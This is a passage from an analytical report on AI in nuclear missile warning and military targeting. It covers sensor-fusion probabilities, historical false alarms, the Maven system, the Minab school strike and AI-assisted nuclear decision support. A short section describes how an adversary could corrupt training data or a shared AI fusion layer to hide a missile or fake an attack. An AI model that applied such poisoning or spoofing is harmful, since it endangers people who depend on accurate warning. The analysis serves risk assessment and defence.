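Here, that is 0.999 × 0.000001, divided by a total alarm probability of about 0.000101. The answer is about 1%. It may be easier to picture a billion periods, of which 1,000 contain an attack:

| | Attacks detected | False alarms | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|---|---|
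| One sensor gives an alarm | 999 | 100,000 | about 1% |
| A second, independent sensor agrees | 998 | 10 | about 99% |
| A second sensor agrees, but also errs 20% of the time when the first does | 998 | 20,000 | about 5% |

The second sensor is equally accurate in the last two rows, which differ in how often both sensors give a false alarm together. If the sensors are independent, the second will also give a false alarm in only one in 10,000 of the first sensor's false alarms. If it does so in a fifth of them, its agreement adds very little. Even a rate of 1% would lower the probability of a real attack to about 50%, from 99% with independent sensors.

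The starting probability matters just as much. If officers believe during a crisis that the chance of an attack is one in a thousand, a single alarm from the same sensor implies a 91% chance that the attack is real. The sensor has not improved, so if they overestimate the danger, they will put far too much faith in a false alarm.

### Why a shared AI layer could weaken the second check

Dual phenomenology keeps errors independent by using two different kinds of sensor to confirm an attack. Sunlight reflecting off a cloud can resemble a missile plume on an infrared sensor, but it produces no radar echo. In 1960 the new warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the rising moon, but an infrared satellite would not have registered the moon as a rocket engine.

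The public two-sensor rule is looser than its name suggests. Saltini and colleagues write that the American system issues an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems detect a potential threat. Hays suggests that SBIRS data alone might be enough to wake the president. His version fits the timings better, because satellite data can justify a threat conference several minutes before any radar can confirm the launch. The two accounts may also refer to different decisions, since officers need less evidence to start a conference than to declare high confidence in an attack. According to the published Pentagon guidance that Hays quotes, two independent sources "help clarify the operational situation" and give an assessment the highest possible credibility. The quoted guidance describes the benefit of a second source but doesn't specify what officers should do if the radar has not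 reported yet.

Now suppose one AI model processes both feeds. A satellite detects what looks like a plume over Siberia. The model searches the radar data along the path a missile would take and finds a faint echo. It would have discarded the echo as noise on the radar data alone, but it accepts it because of the satellite track. The display then shows two sensors in agreement. An officer who treats the echo as independent confirmation will believe the chance of an attack is about 99%, when the true figure may be closer to 5%.

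Errors could also coincide because the same flawed simulation produced the model's training data for both sensors, or because one faulty software update affected both. Conventional fusion software can have these problems too, but engineers can trace them more easily in written rules than in a trained model.

AI fusion can still be useful, because combining weak signals can reveal missiles that either sensor would miss alone. Good statistical methods also allow for shared errors if designers know how large they are. But combining the signals makes the sensor reports less independent. Designers could process each feed separately, ideally with different software, and show officers those results alongside the fused estimate. Data provenance, a record of where each piece of information came from, would also help, and the Defense Innovation Unit has requested it. With that record, an analyst who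 had time to check could see that the supposed radar confirmation depended on the satellite track.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a large Soviet missile attack because realistic exercise data had got into the live warning system. Fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers contacted the sensor sites directly, learned that no satellite or radar had detected an attack, and determined within about six minutes that the alarm was false. Hays notes that the threat conference never advanced to the next stage.

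A program that compared the displays with the raw sensor data would have caught this mistake and would not have needed AI. An AI model that received the exercise data as if they had come from sensors might have done worse than the officers, because engineers would probably have trained it on simulated attacks like the one on the screens that morning.

A computer chip worth less than a dollar caused the false alarms of June 1980. NORAD tested its communication lines by constantly sending messages that reported zero missiles. On 3 June the chip failed and replaced some of the zeros with twos, so displays at other headquarters showed attacks of varying size. Bomber crews started their engines. The numbers changed without any sensible pattern, command posts had different totals, and the sensors had reported nothing. The fault produced another false alarm three days later.

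Using AI to combine the satellite and radar data would not have prevented this, because the error entered the messages after the sensor data had been processed. A separate anomaly-detection program might have flagged the nonsensical totals. An ordinary error check on each message would also have caught the problem.

The 1983 false alarm was a better case for AI. On 26 September, a new Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Sunlight had reflected off high clouds at an angle that the system's designers had not allowed for. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a malfunction because he thought the United States would not start a war with five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches.

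A classifier trained on many examples of sunlit clouds might have rejected those detections. But the warning system was new and the alignment of sun, cloud and satellite was unusual, so its engineers might not have had examples of it. Without them, a trained model could have made the same mistake as the existing software, which reported launches with high confidence. A second satellite with a different viewing angle would also have helped.

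In January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket rising off Norway that resembled an American submarine-launched missile. The rocket was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose nuclear briefcase was activated. Within minutes, the trajectory showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Analysts still disagree about how close Russia came to a serious decision.

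In 1995 the radar correctly detected a rocket. An infrared satellite that confirmed the launch would have made the warning look more credible, even though the rocket was harmless. Better fusion of sensor data could therefore have made things worse unless it also included the Norwegian notice. A language model searching diplomatic messages and launch notices might have found that notice, as might a clerk with a reliable list of telephone numbers.

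Agahi (2026) argues in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI could help operators recognise faulty sensors, and notes that technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms. That is a reasonable use of AI, but of the false alarms in 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995, only the 1983 one happened because a sensor system mistook something natural for a missile. Exercise data caused the 1979 alarm, a faulty communications chip caused the 1980 alarm, and a lost notice led to the 1995 alarm. Four cases are too few to give a rate, and governments may have kept others secret, but these suggest that a warning system needs checks on its messages and procedures as much as it needs better classification of missile plumes.

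The 1983 and 1995 alarms happened in Soviet and Russian systems. Neither Russia nor China has published as much detail about the software its warning crews use today as the United States has in contracts and announcements.

### How much AI can learn without an attack

The strongest argument for AI is that the number of false tracks is likely to grow without it. Stengel told C4ISRNet that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks. SciTec says its new software makes the system more sensitive, so an upgrade that helps find fainter missiles will probably also give operators more clutter to sort through. If a filter cut 1,200 false alarms per real event by 80%, operators would still face 240, but they could give each one five times as much attention. Hays adds that clearer early data could allow a longer discussion among more people.

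Machine learning suits this sorting task well because sensors produce thousands of examples a month, and analysts can often establish afterwards whether there was a launch. Agahi describes a related use, in which software compares the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. The many missiles fired in recent wars have added real examples, mostly of shorter-range weapons.

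There are no examples of a nuclear attack on the United States to train a model on. Engineers can use data from missile tests, space launches and regional wars, but a test usually involves one or a few missiles launched from a known site in peacetime. An attack might involve hundreds of missiles, along with jamming, decoys and damaged sensors. A model that made no errors on test launches could still fail in those conditions.

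The false-track study has a smaller version of this problem. It found that the software discarded no real events, but the strength of that finding depends on how many real events were in the data, and that number is not public. If the 100,000 tracks matched the ratio that Sodders gives, about 83 of them were real. Even with no misses in 83 cases, the true miss rate could be as high as 3.5% at the usual 95% confidence level. The researchers may have included many more real events than that, which would make the result stronger. But the 80% cut in false tracks is much easier to establish than a miss rate close to zero.

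Synthetic data can fill some of the gaps, and the Defense Innovation Unit says it will favour vendors who can generate or use it. Engineers can simulate 300 missiles at once, or test a model with half the sensors removed. But a simulation contains only what its designers thought of. If they assume that an enemy will launch from known silo fields, a model can score perfectly on thousands of simulated attacks and still handle an attack from elsewhere badly. Stengel said that engineers also have to add new and modified missiles to the training scenarios. Until they do, the software may be least reliable on these missiles, which are also the ones officers know least about.

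An adversary can also try to mislead the software. Decoys are an old problem, and Hays adds the risk that an enemy could corrupt training data or manipulate shared data streams. If the software discards false tracks, an attacker has a reason to make a real missile look like one. Countries that test missiles in view of American satellites already have some control over the software's training data.

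Deception could also make an attack appear where there is none. A nuclear state would have little to gain from convincing the United States that it had launched missiles, but a third party, or a hacker who did not understand the consequences, might be less careful. Two independent sensors make this harder, because someone would have to fool both consistently. But if a single AI layer combines their data, corrupting that layer might be enough.

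### How much weight to give uncertified sensors

SBIRS has nuclear certification, meaning it has passed a formal process to check that it will perform exactly as intended, even in a crisis or under attack. The detailed rules are classified. Many newer sensors that could contribute to nuclear warning lack this certification, and Hays thinks the United States is deploying them faster than it is deciding how to certify them.

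The Space Force plans to rely more on large numbers of satellites in low and medium orbits. Its 2027 budget request contained no money for the two Next-Gen OPIR satellites meant to watch the northern polar region, which missiles from Russia would cross. The Space Force argued that the lower satellites would cover the area. The House Armed Services Committee disagreed and authorised $415 million to continue the polar programme, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Space Force FY27 Budget Request for Key Orbital Capabilities*.

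The committee had some reason for caution. An internal report from January 2026 warned of a high probability of finding "mission-critical defects" in the new low-orbit network only after its satellites were in space. According to Bloomberg's account, carried by The Straits Times as *US Space Force missile alert satellites at risk of critical defects*, the report partly blamed a strategy that put delivery ahead of assured performance. It also credited the programme with revolutionising missile surveillance and said that contractors were dealing with the problems. At the time, 42 of 154 planned satellites were in orbit, counting both communications relays and missile trackers.

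In February 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit announced plans to test low-cost, commercially derived sensors in orbit within two years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon’s Commercial Tech Hub on the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors*. The sensors are meant to track ballistic and hypersonic missiles and to tell decoys from real threats.

A cheap sensor can still be useful in warning. In the earlier example, one alarm from an excellent sensor implied a 1% chance of attack. Suppose a cheaper, independent sensor, which detects 90% of attacks and gives a false alarm 1% of the time, also raises an alarm. The probability of attack rises to 47%. If the second sensor's false-alarm rate is really 10%, the probability rises only to 8%. Officers who do not know which rate is right cannot tell whether the chance of attack is nearly half or still below 10%.

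This is why certification matters even for a sensor that seems to work well. An AI model could assign the cheaper sensor a weight automatically, but the right weight would depend on the sensor's error rate, and a few quiet months in orbit would not reveal how it behaves under attack. Until testing has established that rate, warning officers could reasonably use an uncertified sensor to decide where to point a better one, without counting its data as confirmation of an attack. Because the new satellites mostly carry infrared sensors, like SBIRS, even a certified one that agreed with SBIRS would not replace a radar.

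## Battlefield data feeds: from sensors to proposed targets

Missile warning crews use a few kinds of sensor to watch for one very rare event, but officers in a conventional headquarters receive far more data from drones, satellites, radars, listening posts and their own soldiers than they can look at. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

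Armed forces now use AI to sort battlefield data, put it on a map and propose targets. The best-documented example is the American Maven Smart System, a decision-support system. Such software displays, predicts, ranks or recommends, and leaves the decision to a person.

### From sensor reports to a shared map

Each source supplies different information. Drone video shows what a vehicle looks like. A radar gives its position and speed but usually not its type. An intercepted radio signal may reveal that a command post is transmitting without revealing which building it is in. Satellites cover a wide area, but many can observe a given place only as they pass over it. A patrol can report things that no sensor picks up, for example that villagers now use a barn as a clinic.

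Software first puts these reports into a common form that records what the object is, where it was, when, and which source reported it. It then works out which reports are about the same object. Suppose a drone reports a lorry with a typical position error of 50 metres, a radar reports one with a typical error of 30 metres, and the two positions are 60 metres apart. Errors of that size would often produce such a gap, so the software can reasonably treat the reports as one lorry. Averaging the two positions, with more weight on the radar's, reduces the typical error to about 26 metres. But if the drone's report is ten minutes old and the lorry was moving at 40 kilometres an hour, it could be almost seven kilometres away, and the radar may have found a different one.

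Data fusion is much better at establishing where something is than who is using it today. Averaging records makes a building's position more accurate, but it doesn't make its label more reliable. If two records list a building as a barracks because both labels came from an old database, their agreement is no evidence that soldiers still live there.

Once objects are on the map, staff turn some of them into targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) lists the steps that American soldiers practise: they find possible targets, identify and locate them, narrow the list to those they may lawfully attack, rank these by priority, assign them to units and fire. Analysts then check the damage. Officers call this sequence the kill chain, and AI can help at almost every step.

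### What Maven takes in and what its users approve

Project Maven started as an effort to label objects in drone video. Google, its first big technology partner, left in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over as the main contractor. "Maven" now refers both to the wider programme, which includes the object-recognition models, and to the Maven Smart System, the map and workflow software that displays the models' results.

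In 2024, the version of the system used by US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. People in the industry told CSIS that the number has grown a lot since then. Computer-vision models search satellite images and video for objects such as vehicles. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026) reports that yellow boxes on the screen mark possible targets, while blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. Another program, the AI Asset Tasking Recommender, proposes a weapon for each target.

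In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a detected target and compares nearby aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user then orders the strike and watches the effect through the sensor feeds, all in one program. This keeps a human in the loop, and Palantir says that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. But the software could record the same click whether an officer studied recent pictures of a building before approving a strike on it or checked only that the entry on the screen was complete.

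The main argument for Maven is that it saves time. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said staff used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said people used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems to do what Maven now does in one. Someone could mistype a coordinate in any of those transfers, so Maven probably reduces errors too.

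Large language models, added later, answer questions about documents that users upload, look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest possible courses of action. An unnamed official credited them with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision. Without a definition of targeting speed, these figures are better read as the official's impression than as a measurement.

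Public accuracy figures are old, and the models have since changed. Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg reported in 2024 and Air Force Times repeated in 2026. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Even a model that is right 60% of the time can help an analyst who would otherwise never open most of the images, but it is less useful for deciding what to strike. A single accuracy figure also doesn't show whether the model tends to miss tanks or to label tractors as tanks. The second error is more dangerous for civilians because it could lead to a strike on them.

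In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record by the end of September, a status that gives it a lasting place in the budget. His memo also moved oversight from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to Stanley's office and made the Army responsible for future contracts, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). The number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September, according to a Pentagon official quoted in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). Stanley is also extending the system to logistics, budgeting and force readiness, ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) reports. There is no public sign that this includes nuclear missile readiness.

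### The comparison of 20 people with 2,000

The most repeated claim about Maven is that 20 people can now do the work of 2,000. It comes from Probasco, who studied how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. She wrote that the corps had shown that its cell of roughly 20 people could match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

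The study cites no source for the comparison and does not define performance, which could mean targets per hour, the time from detection to strike, or the share of targets that were correct. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and attended a development exercise in June 2023, so the comparison may well have come from people who had built or used the system.

The two headcounts may not cover the same work either. The 20 people were members of the cell, while the 2,000 seem to include staff who supported the 2003 cell from outside it. At least 21 companies helped develop Maven, and the 20 apparently don't include the company engineers who worked beside the soldiers during exercises. The settings also differed, since the 2003 cell was fighting a war, whereas Scarlet Dragon starts with simulations and ends with live fire at practice targets.

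*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites the study for a hundredfold reduction in the time needed to target accurately, but the study contains no such figure. The paper may have mistaken the ratio of staff, 2,000 to 20, for a ratio of speed. The study supports a more modest claim, that a small team with good software did comparable work in exercises, though it does not state how the work was measured.

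Army leaders also had a goal of 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. If 20 people did nothing else, each decision could get 72 seconds from one person or 36 seconds from each of two people. In March 2026 the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. That doesn't mean people can judge them at the same rate.

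Some evidence from the exercises is more reassuring. Soldiers switched off algorithms when they noticed that accuracy had dropped, and when changing weather made one algorithm worse, they worked with its developers to improve it. Judging accuracy is harder in the first hours of a war, when it may take days to learn whether a label was right.

### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Stanley later said Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that officials relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and to help choose the weapons.

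The Pentagon's totals don't show how much of the targeting Maven did. Planners had probably listed many Iranian bases long before the war, and the system may only have helped to sort them. The totals also leave out how many proposed targets people rejected. A reviewer who rejects one proposal in five is clearly filtering the list, but a rejection rate near zero could mean either that the proposals were excellent or that the reviewer barely checked them.

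The pace of the strikes did not settle the war either. By July Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking American forces in late November. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former American official, argues that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. He is right that a commander cannot learn from a ranked list of targets whether destroying them will make the other side give in. That was also true in Korea and Vietnam, so the confusion is older than AI, but software that can refill the list within minutes may make it easier to put off the question.

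### The strike on the school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Pentagon investigated the strike but had not released its findings by late November. Most of what is known about the findings comes from officials who took part in the inquiry and spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. The Los Angeles Times published Bloomberg's account as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

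The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2017 new walls and entrances separated it from the base, and a 2018 satellite image shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. An American analyst recorded the changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main intelligence database used for targeting. That database still listed the site as military. Staff fed that record into Maven with many others, and the school became a recommended target for the first day.

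Preparing a list of proposed targets used to take hours. With Maven, staff who were under orders to prepare a very large attack quickly did much of this work in several minutes. According to the officials, some people at CENTCOM relied too much on the AI and expected it to flag out-of-date or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. The staff seem to have relied on Maven for a check that nobody had set it up to perform. This is an unusual form of automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants.

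Nobody on CENTCOM's team for preventing civilian harm had reviewed the school before the strike, either. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for this work by roughly 90%, and CENTCOM's had shrunk from ten people to one. The review had become routine but was not compulsory, and nobody can be sure it would have caught the mistake.

People disagree about whether to call this an AI failure. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people, and a Lawfare article argues that the problem is not whether the military used AI in the kill chain. They are right about where the error began, since the false label was years older than the war and there is no public evidence that a computer-vision model mistook the school for a barracks. But the officials' account suggests that AI made it easier for the label to reach a missile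 crew, because staff assembled the list faster and some believed the software was checking it.

A longer target list will tend to contain more errors even if the quality of the records stays the same. Suppose, for illustration, that one record in 200 is wrong. A list of 100 targets would contain half an error on average, and many such lists would have none, while a list of 13,000 would contain about 65. Reviewers would have to catch nearly all of them to keep the number of mistaken strikes from rising, probably with less time for each target. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the Pentagon on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such mistakes often come from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI that merely copies existing tasks can speed up those mistakes.

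NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting staff used seven-year-old imagery that did not show the school. But the commercial picture with the painted walls is even older, so the imagery's age can't be the whole explanation.

A United Nations fact-finding mission gave a different reason for the strike, concluding that the United States had relied on inadequately verified intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime, because the United States knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. This account and the uncorrected record described by Bloomberg's sources could both be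 true, since a report about a commander would have seemed more believable if the database already listed the site as a Guard facility.

Publishing the Pentagon's report might resolve this. Officials told Bloomberg that the inquiry had been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon said in October that it was continuing. Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Members of Congress have drafted provisions to force its release.

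Since the strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said they have already caught some anomalies. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that targeting experts have also proposed automatic comparisons with public services such as Google Maps. Such a check needs no advanced AI and might have stopped the strike if a public map had marked the school, but it would not help with a clinic that opened too recently to be on the map. Officers would need to know which errors the new functions can detect, or they could repeat the misunderstanding.

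### Delta, Gospel and Lavender

Ukraine's Delta helps soldiers combine and search sensor data, much as Maven's map does. Kahn and colleagues list it with two other Ukrainian programs, GisArta and Kropyva, and together the three also provide recommendations based on algorithms. Ukraine has had mixed results with automatic target recognition, which is different from a shared map. A Ukrainian drone developer told Air Force Times that automatic targeting finds less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. He was talking about recognition by drones, so his complaint is little evidence of how well Delta works. There is much less public evidence on the accuracy of Delta's recommendations than on how widely Ukrainians use such tools.

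Israel's Gospel and Lavender are more controversial. Gospel mainly proposes buildings and other sites as targets, while Lavender picks out people. The Israeli military has used both in Gaza to generate recommendations and search large databases of suspected combatants.

Early reports said Lavender produced names that human operators had only seconds to review before a strike. Kahn and colleagues think this account is probably wrong. They interpret later reporting as showing that the results reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had decided to accept under their rules of engagement.

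The disagreement is partly about who made the important choice. If operators had only seconds to review each name, their review was close to meaningless. If commanders set the confidence threshold, they decided in advance how many mistakes they would tolerate. Suppose a system gives 1,000 people an average score of 0.9 and another 1,000 an average of 0.7, and that the scores are accurate probabilities. Using the same software, a commander who accepts only the first group should expect about 100 wrong names, while one who accepts both should expect about 400.

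The second account therefore doesn't make the use of Lavender harmless. The two accounts are also compatible, because a commander could accept weak evidence and leave little time for review. Judging either claim would require the actual thresholds and error rates. What reviewers checked about each name would also matter, since they could confirm in seconds that a person is an adult man but might need hours to confirm that he belongs to an armed group.

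In Israel's case, the dispute is about people who may or may not belong to an armed group. Membership is harder to establish from data than whether an object is a tank, and a mistake about a person is also less likely to be discovered afterwards.

### Joining all the services' data

The American army, navy, air force and space force built many of their sensors and networks separately, and these often cannot exchange data. The Pentagon's plan to connect them is called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or CJADC2. "Joint" refers to the services, "combined" to allies, and "all-domain" to land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. CJADC2 is a goal that many programs are supposed to serve, not a single system.

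The plan has three parts, called sense, make sense and act. In a simple case, an Air Force drone sees a launcher, software compares the sighting with Navy radar data and proposes an Army battery to strike it, and an officer approves the shot. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) places AI mainly in the second part, where software organises and analyses incoming data.

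Maven is becoming central to the plan. The Pentagon asked for $2.3 billion in its 2027 budget for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, a related battle-management platform, and Feinberg told officials to consider a CJADC2 office as Maven's permanent home. In April 2025, GAO found that the Pentagon had no framework to guide the CJADC2 effort and no concrete goals for tracking its progress. It also found duplicated work, restrictive data-sharing rules and little awareness of lessons from other experiments.

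Fujimoto and Benz point out that the Pentagon's 2022 strategy for the earlier, American-only version of CJADC2 had five lines of effort, the fourth of which was to integrate nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The strategy shows an intention to connect the two, but it is not evidence that Maven supplies data to nuclear commanders today or that AI would have any part in a nuclear order. Integration could mean as little as a shared radio link, or it could mean that conventional and nuclear command posts see the same fused picture. A mistake like the one at Minab would be much more serious in the second case.

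### Dependence on commercial models

Maven's language tools have run on Claude, a model made by Anthropic, which was the first leading AI developer to offer its models on classified networks. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed any lawful use of Claude. Anthropic refused to give up its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which requires military contractors to remove Claude from products they use in Pentagon work. President Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months.

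The war began within hours of Trump's order. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that CENTCOM used Claude in the strikes anyway, for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted that the department had depended on one AI vendor and could not easily start using another, because fitting a model into classified systems takes a lot of work. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have since agreed to supply models for classified networks. When CSIS examined the question, it was unclear which of these models, if any, would become available in Maven.

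Courts have disagreed about the label. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2–1, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

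The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The argument applies to some degree to every company that trains and updates a model for the military, so replacing Claude would leave the military dependent on another supplier. Officers who had learned where Claude tends to go wrong would have to learn where the new model does, and engineers would have to repeat their tests, because two models can give different answers to the same question about the same intelligence report.

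## Decision support: displays, forecasts and recommended options

Maven helps conventional headquarters choose targets. Nuclear commanders also want software that helps leaders decide faster, and its effect on a president would depend greatly on its output. A president shown a map of a rival's missile launchers would still have many possible responses to consider, but one given a single recommended response could do little except accept or refuse it.

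### Four kinds of output

Suppose the United States is in a standoff with another nuclear-armed state, and satellites photograph 12 of that state's mobile missile launchers leaving their base. The state may be sending them on an annual exercise, hiding them from an American attack it fears, or preparing to fire.

A display shows what sensors and units have reported. Here it is a map with a symbol for each launcher and the time it was last seen. The president can still ask anything about the launchers, but someone decided what the map would include long before the crisis. If the map has no place for a diplomat's note that the exercise happens every year at this time, he will see the alarming information about the launchers without that reassurance.

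A forecast estimates what will happen next, such as a 70% chance that the launchers will be ready to fire within six hours. This forecast is likely to turn the discussion to what the United States should do in those six hours. However, launchers can be ready to fire without anyone intending to fire them. Engineers could train a program to predict readiness because launchers have left their bases many times, but, as with missile warning, there are no real attacks from which a program could learn when launchers will fire. If an officer shortens the forecast to "a 70% chance of a launch" in a briefing, the estimate no longer has any basis.

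Suppose the software makes a ranked list of three possible responses, scoring each from 0 to 10 on how well it protects American bombers and how well it avoids provoking the other side. The scores here are invented. The last two columns give each response's total when protection counts for 60% and when it counts for 40%.

| Response | Protects bombers | Avoids provocation | Total (60% protection) | Total (40% protection) |
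|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put bombers on higher alert | 9 | 3 | 6.6 | 5.4 |
| Quietly move bombers to other bases | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Call the other leader and wait | 2 | 9 | 4.8 | 6.2 |

Putting the bombers on alert ranks first with one set of weights and last with the other, although the scores are the same. A president would probably want to decide for himself how much risk of provocation to accept, because that is a political judgement. If a contractor fixed the weights when writing the software, the president may not know that the contractor has already made that decision.

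A recommendation gives the president one option, such as putting the bombers on higher alert now. The president can refuse, but then has to think of an alternative, which staff may need time to prepare. The recommendation may also depend on the map, the forecast and the scores, so a mistake in any of them could have produced it, and its wording would not reveal the mistake.

Narrowing the options is often useful, because a president with ten minutes to decide cannot read every report. Human staff have always narrowed them for him, and the book in the "football" is a short list of strike options. But if the list leaves out a phone call to the other leader, the president can ask a general why, and the general will know whether he forgot it. A language model will also give a reason when asked, but that reason may have little to do with how it produced the list.

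### Where software could enter nuclear decisions

Different nuclear decisions call for different outputs, and the mistakes to worry about differ too.

| Decision | What software could provide | A damaging mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a warning | A display of missile tracks and a forecast of where they will land | A false track appears as a confirmed missile |
| Changing alert levels | A forecast of what the other side is preparing | The software labels an exercise as preparation for war |
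| Protecting forces | A ranked list of bombers or command posts to move | The move looks to the other side like preparation for an attack |
| Routing messages | A recommended path for an order | The order goes through a damaged link and arrives late |
| Adapting strike plans | A ranked list of targets and available weapons | An out-of-date record puts the wrong site on the list |
| Choosing a response | A set of options, or a single recommendation | The list leaves out the option to wait |

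Some of this software already exists and does not need AI. Saltini and colleagues describe programs that calculate each incoming missile's path, point of impact and time of arrival. They also describe decision-assistance software at Strategic Command and NORAD that quickly presents options and their consequences, and planning tools that let commanders run "what-if" simulations.

AI could make the biggest difference to adaptive nuclear planning. Saltini and colleagues expect planning software to continuously generate, compare and reorder strike options as new intelligence arrives. If one of the 12 launchers drove into a forest, the software might move it up the target list, find a submarine within range and propose a change to the plan. Officers would review the change before anyone acted on it. After a strike, the software could compare new satellite pictures with old ones and revise the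 list again.

Each such change affects the rest of the plan. Suppose the warhead for the launcher had been one of two assigned to a silo. With the true missile reliability of 0.80 from the earlier example, reassigning it would lower the chance of destroying the silo from 0.92 to 0.72. An officer who saw only that the software had found a weapon for the launcher would not know about this reduction. The database behind the list could also be wrong, as it was at Minab.

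Saltini and colleagues acknowledge that much of this is inference, because most details of NC3 are classified. For example, they expect the next version of a Navy data link to use AI, although its maker, BAE Systems, does not mention AI in its description. The word "adaptive" in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review is also weak evidence, because it describes a goal that planners could meet at least partly with faster conventional software.

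### What Strategic Command and the Air Force want

General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said in October 2024 that the command was developing AI-enabled decision-support tools under human leadership. A month later, according to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), he gave the example of a president asking for something new, and said he would rather promise options in "a couple of minutes" than in a couple of hours. He also wanted AI to help process intelligence and report the status of his forces. He said the command did not have, and never would have, a machine like the one in the film *WarGames*, which takes control of the nuclear arsenal.

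His example fits a slower crisis better, perhaps a conventional war in which a president asks for a limited nuclear strike that is not already in the book of strike options. It cannot be about a president facing incoming missiles, because the planners would never have had a couple of hours. In the slower crisis, preparing options in minutes would leave more time to discuss them. But the president might instead decide two hours sooner, before a ceasefire offer arrives or a general changes his mind. The outcome depends on whether anyone insists on using the time saved for discussion.

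Cotton's 2025 statement to Congress was the first from Strategic Command to include a separate section on AI in NC3. He called AI "central" to modernising the system, where it would help to process data, share information with allies and support decisions. He also said that human judgement would remain the final authority on nuclear use.

Air Force and Space Force officers described more specific uses at a 2025 symposium that TWZ attended. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force wanted AI to predict when communications equipment would need maintenance and to spot trends in cyberattacks. Major General Ty Neuman, the planning director at Air Force Global Strike Command, wanted AI to choose the fastest and most secure path for sending an order from the president to the forces. He said that signals will travel in a hundred directions and that an operator will not be able to tell which routes an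 enemy has compromised.

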